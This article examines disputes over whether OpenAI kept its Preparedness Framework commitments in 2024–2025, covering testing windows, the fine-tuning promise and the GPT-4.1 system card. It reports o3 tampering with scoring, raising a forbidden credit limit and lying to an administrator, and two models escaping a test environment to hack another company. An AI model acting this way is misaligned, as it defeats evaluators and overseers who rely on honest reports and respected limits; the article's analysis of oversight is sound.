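# Disputes over whether OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework commitments, 2024–2025

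## What OpenAI promised in 2023, and the main views on whether it kept its word

The Preparedness Framework is the policy under which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its AI models for severe risks and decides whether to develop or release them. OpenAI published version 1 (labelled "Beta") on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it, interprets it and can amend it. In 2024 and 2025, former employees, journalists and watchdog groups accused the company of rushing the tests, releasing models without safety reports and then weakening the document. OpenAI replied that its practices had stayed rigorous and that it had always meant the document to change. Much of the dispute is about the exact wording of version 1.

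### Categories, levels and limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI picked four kinds of danger to measure, the Tracked Categories, and defined four risk levels for each: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The table paraphrases the upper three levels.

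| Tracked Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast at key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | Develops exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
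| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does the laboratory work itself through connected equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can move almost anyone to act against their own interest |
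| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on simple code | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a real step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research entirely alone |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and said it would keep refining them. It also promised to look for "unknown unknowns", dangers outside the four categories.

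Each model receives two ratings per category. The pre-mitigation rating describes the model before OpenAI adds safety measures, and it determines how tightly the company must guard the model against theft. The post-mitigation rating describes the model after measures such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or restricting it to trusted users. OpenAI may release a model for use outside the company only if its post-mitigation rating is Medium or below in every category, and may develop it further only if that rating is High or below in every category. The limits also apply if a model is forecast to exceed them. For a model rated Critical before mitigation, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks on its own initiative.

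### From a test result to a decision

Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework ends with two hypothetical scenarios, one of which involves a dangerously persuasive model. In that scenario, the Preparedness team, which designs and runs the tests, examines a newly trained model and raises its pre-mitigation rating for persuasion to High in the monthly report, with evidence attached. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by OpenAI's leadership, and the group's chair accepts the evidence. OpenAI then may not release the model until mitigations lower the risk to Medium, and it must protect the model from theft, in this case probably by foreign disinformation groups.

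The Preparedness team works out the mitigations with colleagues, the SAG endorses the plan, and the SAG chair takes it to the leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates), which makes the decision. The board of directors receives the same documents and can overrule the leadership, but in the scenario it does not. Testing continues on the model with and without its mitigations. The pre-mitigation rating stays High, the post-mitigation rating stays Medium, an outside audit confirms the finding, and OpenAI releases the model. The scenario explicitly assumes that OpenAI can find qualified and effective auditors.

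So a High rating before mitigation required OpenAI to show that its safeguards worked, not to shelve the model. The SAG advises but cannot block decisions. OpenAI wrote that the leadership could decide without it, and described a pause in development or release as a last resort. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed version 1 but objected to this arrangement. He wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto, and cited the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not stop.

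### Promises about procedure

The risk levels leave a good deal to judgement. OpenAI's promises about procedure are easier to hold against its conduct. In the same document OpenAI (2023) undertook to provide:

- tests before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including after every more-than-twofold increase in effective compute (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms) and after any major algorithmic breakthrough;
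- tests of fine-tuned models as well as base models, meaning versions that OpenAI has trained further for a particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place, to approximate the worst that a determined misuser could achieve;
- a monthly report from the Preparedness team to the SAG, the leadership and the board, at a frequency that the SAG's chair, the leadership or the board can change;
- audits of the test results and mitigations by qualified, independent third parties, at a cadence that the SAG sets or when the leadership or the board asks;
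- safety drills to rehearse fast-moving emergencies, with a recommended minimum of one a year.

The promise to test fine-tuned models is firmer than the promise of third-party audits. It has almost no qualifications, and outsiders took it at face value. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, described fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities as the first step of the procedure. OpenAI set no minimum frequency for audits, so a long gap between them would not violate the text, but holding none at all would be hard to reconcile with its flat statement that third parties will audit the results.

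Version 1 sets no minimum testing time, so three days of testing would satisfy it as well as three months, provided that OpenAI ran the promised tests. OpenAI also did not promise to publish the results. Reports and decisions were to be visible to the board and, with redactions, to staff. The announcement that accompanied the framework mentioned a plan to share updates externally, but Mowshowitz remarked that a commitment to publish the reports "would be even better". Without such a commitment, outsiders have little means of finding out whether the monthly reports and the drills took place.

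### The White House and Seoul pledges

The promise to publish safety reports comes from separate commitments to governments. In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish reports on all significant new public releases within scope. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, and the text gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Each report was to cover the safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it was responsible to publicise them), important limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

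At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework and to be publicly transparent about how they carried it out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the social benefit. The commitments covered highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but did not specify a separate report for every model. Neither text set a deadline for publishing a report after a release.

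OpenAI usually meets the reporting pledge by publishing a system card, a public report on a model's safety tests. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI stated that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems" and listed the cards it had issued since signing, including those for GPT-4o and o1. It also promised to publish a card for deep research, a product it had just launched, before expanding access. This allowed a limited first release without a card. The word "frontier" also matters because a company can say that the pledge does not cover a new model it does not regard as frontier.

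### The critics' case

Steven Adler has more directly relevant experience than the framework's other public critics. He led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021 and, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Steven Adler*, later led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, which the framework depends on. He left in late 2024 after four years. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he warned that the race to build human-level AI was "a very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). He argued that even a laboratory that sincerely wants to act responsibly faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up. He hoped that laboratories would be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

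On that view, a voluntary framework looks fragile, and Adler thinks OpenAI's has proved so. He accuses the company of failing to keep promises and then removing them. When version 2 appeared without the general requirement to test fine-tuned models, he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quoted him as "overall happy" to see an update, which he said was probably a lot of work and not strictly required. He objected to the unannounced cut, not to revising the framework.

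In late 2025 Adler widened the argument from the framework to the company's general trustworthiness. In an essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he described finding in 2021 that a customer's role-playing game, built on OpenAI's technology, was generating sexual stories, some involving children. He argued that companies that want the public to trust them with far more powerful systems must first show that they can manage the risks of today's systems. A content problem doesn't prove that a company would mishandle catastrophic risks, but Adler's argument is a fair reply to anyone who asks the public to accept internal safety work without evidence.

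Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites another former employee, who wrote anonymously that safety procedures were so siloed that it was impossible to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. This is one unnamed person's account, but it is hard to reconcile with version 1's assurance that reports and decisions would be visible inside OpenAI. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He called for safeguards modeled on the nuclear industry's, which go well beyond anything in the framework.

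### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's defence starts from the text of version 1, which the company called a "living document" in the opening paragraph and marked as a beta. It described the thresholds as speculative and included a procedure for changing the document. The Preparedness team, or any other team, could make a written case with the evidence for and against, which the SAG would assess before the leadership decided. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI restated both limits as current policy and said that it would publish a revised version that year, with changes to thresholds and mitigations. On this account, the critics are treating a research programme as a contract, and it would have been less responsible for OpenAI to leave its rules unchanged after learning from a year of testing.

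An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that reports of reduced testing were not very fair. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced version 2, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and others. This was more than version 1 had required. By 2026 OpenAI had also moved closer to its critics on one point. Its *AI policy window* states that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and calls for mandatory national regulation. OpenAI can hold this position about the future without conceding that it broke any past promise.

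The defence makes a good case that OpenAI had the right to revise the framework, but a weaker one that it was open about the revisions. OpenAI had given notice that thresholds and mitigations would change, but not that it would drop a testing requirement. Mowshowitz also warned readers of version 2 that the document's own list of changes was incomplete.

### The analysts' case

A third group is less concerned with whether OpenAI acted in good faith than with whether the framework could constrain a company that didn't. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, judged version 2 "clearly better but underspecified" in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought its structure made more sense and that it dealt far better with models that act against their developers' intentions inside the company, a danger that version 1 had covered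 in one sentence. But he objected that almost nothing in it specifies how much safety is enough. In *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI commits not to release a model with High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Stein-Perlman pointed out that this wording could fit any level of danger, because OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means.

He was harsher about OpenAI's record under version 1, writing that the company ignored both its promise of independent audits and the "fine-tuned" part of its promise on testing. He therefore called version 2's language on outside review "weaker but more honest". Under version 2, OpenAI decides when a release warrants such a review.

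Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that the new text was clear about OpenAI's intentions, but found it a step backwards on balance. He had written that version 1 would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit. He called version 2 "not meaningfully binding", since the leadership makes every final decision and can rewrite the rules. He also found it too narrow, because it covers only dangers that OpenAI can name and measure in advance. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion as a category in version 2, while Mowshowitz regarded this as the one change he was "definitely not okay with".

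An incident in July 2026 gave some support to their worry about vagueness. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts believed the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. OpenAI did not say directly whether they had, but said that a review was under way. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that the models had crossed the threshold on a plain reading of the framework, but he conceded that its wording covers exploits "of all severity levels" and that the ones used might not qualify. If a critic is unsure whether a break-in at another company meets the highest threshold, that threshold gives OpenAI's leadership wide discretion.

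### Wording, purpose and weakening

People who say that OpenAI "broke its safety commitments" may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

OpenAI breached the wording of its framework if it failed to do what the text in force at the time required. If it released a model in 2024 without testing fine-tuned versions of it, that would be a breach regardless of anything the company wrote in 2025. The "living document" defence fails here because OpenAI still had to follow each rule until it amended it.

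OpenAI can follow every clause of the framework and still breach its purpose. The company described the central thesis of version 1 as "proactive, science-based determinations" of when it is safe to proceed. If staff run each promised test in a few days to meet a launch date that management has already announced, they may comply with the text but learn too little to make that determination. Version 1 set no minimum testing time, so most complaints about haste concern the framework's purpose rather than a specific clause. These complaints depend on how much testing is enough, which reasonable people can disagree about.

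The charge that OpenAI weakened its promise is about the text of the framework. OpenAI was free to change the framework and broke no rule by doing so, but the change may still have left the public with a weaker commitment than before. The evidence comes from comparing the two versions. Other companies face the same accusation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line, a practice its reviewers called "moving goalpost". Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models falls under two of these headings, because he holds that OpenAI did not do the tests while version 1 required them and that it then removed the requirement.

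## Whether safety tests were cut short: GPT-4o in 2024 and o3 in 2025

GPT-4o was the first major model to which OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, two months after the launch, that the Preparedness team had one week to test it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its newest models, including o3. Neither version of the framework sets a minimum testing time, so a short testing period does not by itself violate it. The most serious accusation is that OpenAI failed to test fine-tuned versions of its newer models after promising to do so.

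### One week for GPT-4o

Three people familiar with the launch told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 date for it and that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." Staff expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its much-praised new procedure as an afterthought.

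OpenAI did not deny the timetable, but its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She cited extensive internal and external tests, and multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for further safety work. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed".

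His account of the preparations is the most detailed part of OpenAI's defence. In April he saw that time would be tight and agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch, put human evaluators in several cities on standby, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the SAG that it would have little time to analyse the results. He denied that the team had skimped on the tests, but said that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

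The fallback plan partly addresses the complaint about the party, because OpenAI could have kept its date without releasing a model that had failed. But the plan would have helped only if a week of tests could expose a problem and the SAG had time to recognise it. The critics and the company agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was long enough.

The Post also cited two former employees who had complained about OpenAI's priorities. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a different safety team. William Saunders said there was a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so his remark is evidence of a habit at the company, not of what happened with GPT-4o.

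Nobody in the article named a required test that the team skipped, so the article contains no direct evidence that OpenAI breached version 1's wording. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by releasing lists of the tests the team planned and the tests it finished, along with the dates on which the SAG received and reviewed the results. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies. Days after the article appeared, OpenAI moved the head of the Preparedness team, Aleksander Madry, to other work.

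### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Held had told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later, on 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing windows. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), and they said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. They also described less thorough tests, fewer resources and less time for reducing risks, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

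City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts these testing periods, some shorter than a week, with the six months testers had for GPT-4. One current tester called the haste "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious as its models improved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

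The comparison with GPT-4 is striking but needs some care, because OpenAI tested that model before it had a Preparedness Framework, and its staff have since built many tests that they can reuse. Still, GPT-4 is the best argument for long testing periods. A person familiar with its testing said that evaluators found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, Windows Central reported. A one-week test might have missed them. That delay need not recur if it arose because staff were still designing the tests, but it could if finding the capabilities took weeks of skilled probing.

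OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The company also said that no agreed standard required procedures such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. The spokesperson who complained to Obsolete about how OpenAI's testing was portrayed also referred the publication to the newly issued version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

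In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that advances in reasoning allowed it to improve models with less training, and so to release them more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with "periodic deeper dives" to check that those tests were still reliable.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists four evaluations of biological and chemical capability. All four are sets of written questions, on subjects such as troubleshooting laboratory protocols, that computers can mark quickly. None involves people attempting a task with the model's help. The sample scorecard in version 1 had included a slower kind of test, in which biologists tried to write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some with a search engine alone and others with GPT as well. OpenAI labelled that scorecard illustrative, so it broke no promise by leaving such trials out. But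 automation saved time partly because OpenAI relied on tests that are easy to automate, and a model's scores on written questions are indirect evidence of how much it would help a real person.

### What o3's outside testers could do

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, over 15 days, which was longer than the shortest testing periods in the Financial Times report. OpenAI also gave METR some internal results to help it interpret its own. METR nevertheless wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time…*. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

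METR therefore treated its results as a minimum. It estimated that o3 could succeed half of the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, longer than it had projected from earlier trends. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts. In one exercise, which asked o3 to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR gave runs with successful cheating a score of zero. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that such behaviour might not be visible in the model's outputs.

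Other outside testers reached similarly qualified conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a job that needed more computing credits than the model had and told it not to change the limit. o3 raised the limit from 100 credits to 500 and later lied about it to an administrator. Apollo still thought o3 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through such scheming. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It judged that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. OpenAI also gave government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to the model.

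None of the three organisations reported a danger that should have stopped the release. This counts in OpenAI's favour, although METR's reservations make its finding weaker evidence. METR had also argued, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), that tests just before release do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while staff use it internally. Giving testers more time just before release would not solve that problem.

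### Whether OpenAI tested the models it released

A company can save time by giving testers a checkpoint while training continues. But if further training makes the model more capable, the test results may no longer apply to the released version. A former technical employee called this bad practice in an interview with the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

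In version 1, OpenAI promised to test checkpoints periodically during training, in addition to testing after training, so testing checkpoints is not in itself a breach. According to the o3 system card, OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then a final automated round on the "launch candidates", the versions it intended to release. Outside testers received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, though METR's published findings come from earlier checkpoints. METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, a previous model, rather than the released version.

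So the charge that OpenAI never tested the final model is wrong for o3, at least for the automated tests. A narrower complaint still holds for work that depends on people, such as METR's search for cheating. That work is harder to repeat at the last minute, and testers who did it on a checkpoint have to trust that the released model behaves the same way. OpenAI could support its case by publishing scores for each tested checkpoint alongside those for the released model, with a description of the training in between. If the scores matched, the former employee's objection would be much weaker for o3.

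The practice continued after o3. OpenAI wrote that for GPT-5, its next flagship, it had given outside testers early checkpoints, selected internal results and models with fewer mitigations. Access to models with fewer mitigations matters because a tester who meets constant refusals learns little about what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

### Adler's proposal for a minimum testing period

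On 16 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times report, Steven Adler published a proposal for a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. The proposal's subtitle was "When rushing wins, we all lose. Safety shouldn't put you behind." If every developer had to wait equally long, a company that tested carefully would not fall behind one that did not.

A minimum testing period would address the gap in the framework. It would have given the GPT-4o team a reason to refuse a release date that left them a week for testing, and journalists could check compliance without seeing any internal report. But a company could run the same quick tests and then wait for the period to end, so the rule would work best alongside a list of required tests. Version 1's promise to test fine-tuned models was one of the few such requirements OpenAI had committed to.

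### What fine-tuning can reveal

Prompting a model doesn't change its parameters, so a tester sees only the abilities that ordinary training and a well-written request bring out, and the model may refuse to answer. In a fine-tuning test, staff collect examples of a dangerous task, train a copy of the model on them, which changes its parameters, and measure how well the copy performs. This takes custom data, computing power and often outside experts, so it is easy to drop when the schedule is rushed.

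The o3 tests illustrate the first part of the gap. On questions about planning a biological attack, the launch candidates refused every operational step. A "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained further so that it would not refuse, scored above 20% on each of the five stages from idea to release. Because removing refusals does not teach a model any biology, a copy trained specifically on the task might score higher still. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that more fine-tuning could bring out behaviour that did not appear in its tests.

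The difference matters most when a model is close to a threshold, because a modest gain from fine-tuning could then change its rating. OpenAI rated o3 below High for biological and chemical capability, but wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, a capability that would have meant a High rating.

### Whether OpenAI kept the fine-tuning promise

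OpenAI's promise in version 1 covers both base models with tailored prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". An earlier passage is looser, mentioning "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements", such as tailored prompts, as ways to approach the worst case. OpenAI could cite that passage to argue that good prompting was enough, but the argument is weak because the promise includes fine-tuned versions in addition to tailored prompts.

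Adler raised the issue in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, while version 1 was still in force. He called OpenAI's commitment "truly laudable" and wrote that no other company had made one as strong, but after reviewing the public reports he could not tell whether OpenAI was honouring it. He urged companies that could not yet do such tests to adopt intermediate improvements. A commenter named Daniel, whose team had helped to start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning then that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. He said his colleagues had agreed that it eventually would.

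Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist on release day, because users go on to develop better scaffolds. This does limit what any pre-release test can establish, but companies should still test the specialised versions they could make. One participant in the discussion suspected that companies sometimes don't test even the specialised versions they already have.

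The Financial Times went further than Adler, reporting that OpenAI had tested fine-tuned versions of only its older, less capable models, according to The Decoder. In the safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. It was unclear how o1 or o3-mini would perform after the same fine-tuning.

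OpenAI released both o1 and o3-mini under version 1, so they are the clearest candidates for a breach. The company replied that no common standard requires fine-tuning, but this is irrelevant because version 1 was OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI could better argue that helpful-only models count as fine-tuned versions, since it makes them by further training and they lack some of the usual mitigations. But a general-purpose model that answers everything is hard to describe as "designed for" one kind of misuse. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not keep this promise for every model, as Stein-Perlman had also concluded.

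Only evidence from inside OpenAI could prove whether it kept this commitment. Version 1 called for a regularly updated scorecard and monthly reports, which should show which versions of o1 and o3-mini the team tested in each Tracked Category, and when. If they contain results for versions trained on particular kinds of misuse, OpenAI kept the commitment but did not publish the evidence, and if they do not, it breached the wording. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results for models both with and without mitigations, because either set alone can mislead. It found that companies rarely evaluated both and often reported results too vague to guide policy.

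The case of o3 is less clear because OpenAI released the model on 16 April 2025, the day after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework took effect. Much of the testing had therefore taken place under the previous version.

### How version 2 changed the promise

Version 2 still commits OpenAI to estimating what a determined misuser could get a model to do. Staff are to test with the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a helpful-only version of the model, which almost never refuses on safety grounds. They should also adapt the tests to the access OpenAI expects users to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model. Fine-tuning, which version 1 required in tests of every model, thus became an example of what might be appropriate when OpenAI releases the weights. Under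 this wording, testing the helpful-only version of o3 was probably enough, since OpenAI did not release o3's weights.

A reasonable argument for the new rule is that someone who can reach a model only through OpenAI's service cannot retrain it at will, so a test of a retrained copy may exaggerate what that person could do. But thieves could retrain a stolen model, and version 1 had used the rating before mitigation to decide how tightly to guard against theft. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune some models through its service. Version 2 lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back within its scope, but it does not require staff to then test a version fine-tuned for misuse.

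In the change log at the end of version 2, OpenAI did not mention that it had narrowed the requirement. In the relevant entry, it promised "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and a range of techniques for approximating what misusers could achieve. Someone who read only that entry would probably conclude that the testing rules had become more thorough. The log was not limited to improvements, since OpenAI also listed its decision to "deprioritize safety drills". Adler's description of the change as quiet is accurate, although anyone could find the new wording by comparing the two documents, as he did.

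## The missing GPT-4.1 safety report and the April 2025 rewrite

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of three models for software developers, without a system card. According to Goldman and Kahn, the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework the next day. Goldman and Kahn's article dates the release to 15 April, but the programmer Simon Willison blogged about the launch on 14 April. The date matters because version 1 of the framework was still in force on 14 April.

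OpenAI had already released one product that year before its system card was ready. Deep research, which searches the web and writes reports, launched in early February, weeks before its card. OpenAI (2025) had promised the card only before wider access, so the delay alone broke no promise, but the first users could not look up the company's test results. By mid-April, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed deep research among the releases with published findings. GPT-4.1 is a harder case because OpenAI's explanation implied that the company did not have to publish a card at all.

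### Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". The table compares GPT-4.1's scores on three benchmarks with those of four older OpenAI models.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 49.3% | 38.0% |
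| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 69.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% | 36.7% |

OpenAI's argument depends on the lower two rows. It had already tested and released o1 and o3-mini, which were clearly better than GPT-4.1 at science and mathematics, so GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be more dangerous in biology or chemistry. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity and automated AI research, where programming skill matters most and GPT-4.1 had the highest score.

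OpenAI's own use of the word "frontier" also weakens its case for not counting GPT-4.1 as a frontier model. In the announcement of version 2, OpenAI counted GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 among its frontier releases, and GPT-4.1 beat all four on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI also planned to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July because GPT-4.1 matched or improved on it in many key capabilities at a much lower cost.

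### GPT-4.1 under each set of rules

OpenAI did not breach version 1 of the framework by releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, because version 1 contained no promise to publish test results. It mentioned system cards only as an example of safety work OpenAI already did. Version 1 did require OpenAI to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in ability. GPT-4.1's gain of 21 percentage points over GPT-4o on a programming benchmark looks like such a change, so OpenAI had to test the model.

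Version 2 did not yet apply on the launch date, but it did in May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. It covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability ..." and whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and its gains were expected, neither example covers it. OpenAI could also argue that a model weaker than o1 in several areas had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold. The SAG decides ambiguous cases.

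OpenAI promises in version 2 to publish its results under the framework for "major deployments", a term it does not define there. Adding a model to ChatGPT is a major deployment in the ordinary sense. But OpenAI could reply that a model outside the framework has no such results to publish.

The White House pledge comes closest to requiring a report. It applies to models beyond the industry frontier, so whether it covers GPT-4.1 depends on how that frontier is defined. If the frontier is GPT-4 and the other models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 is easily beyond it, and the pledge required OpenAI to publish a report. If the frontier moves as models improve, OpenAI can point to the higher scores of o1 and o3-mini. The fixed frontier fits the wording better, but it would eventually oblige companies to report on models that nobody considers advanced. The Seoul pledge supports the critics' case less because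 it does not require a report on each model.

So OpenAI probably broke no clear rule by not publishing a system card, largely because the company itself decides which of its models count as frontier models. To challenge that judgement, outsiders would need the dangerous-capability results that a card would contain. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful recent models.

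### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI did publish some safety results for GPT-4.1 a month after the launch. In May 2025 it opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that shows how its models score on a set of standard tests. GPT-4.1's scores, as VentureBeat reported them, were:

- 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to standard harmful requests, and 0.86 on a harder set;
- 0.96 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where o3 and GPT-4o mini did better;
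- 0.40 and 0.63 for accuracy on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and PersonQA;
- 0.71 for obeying the operator's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them.

These results are useful to a business choosing a model, and the jailbreak scores partly meet the White House pledge to report on adversarial testing. But none of them measures help with biological weapons, hacking or automated AI research, which version 2's Tracked Categories cover. A jailbreak score measures how easily someone can get past a model's refusals, while the Preparedness Framework is meant to measure how much dangerous help the model could then give.

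It is unclear whether OpenAI still updates the Hub. By September 2026, the company was publishing safety results on a separate deployment safety site. The site includes a dated list of changes to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, for example, OpenAI noted that it had revised some of the alignment tests and added the model's scores on the new versions.

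### What changed between version 1 and version 2

OpenAI ended version 2 with a log of twelve "key changes". The last column of the table shows whether each difference from version 1 appears in that log.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy; a search for unknown dangers | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement; five Research Categories for further study | Yes, except the end of the search for unknown dangers |
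| Levels | Low, Medium, High and Critical risk | High and Critical capability | Yes |
| Release rule | Risk after mitigation must be Medium or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model with High capability | In part |
| Safety drills | At least one a year recommended | No drills promised | Yes |
| Audits | Independent third parties audit test results and mitigations | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are available | No |
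| Regular reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and board | Reports to the SAG on each covered deployment | New reports listed, but not the end of the monthly ones |
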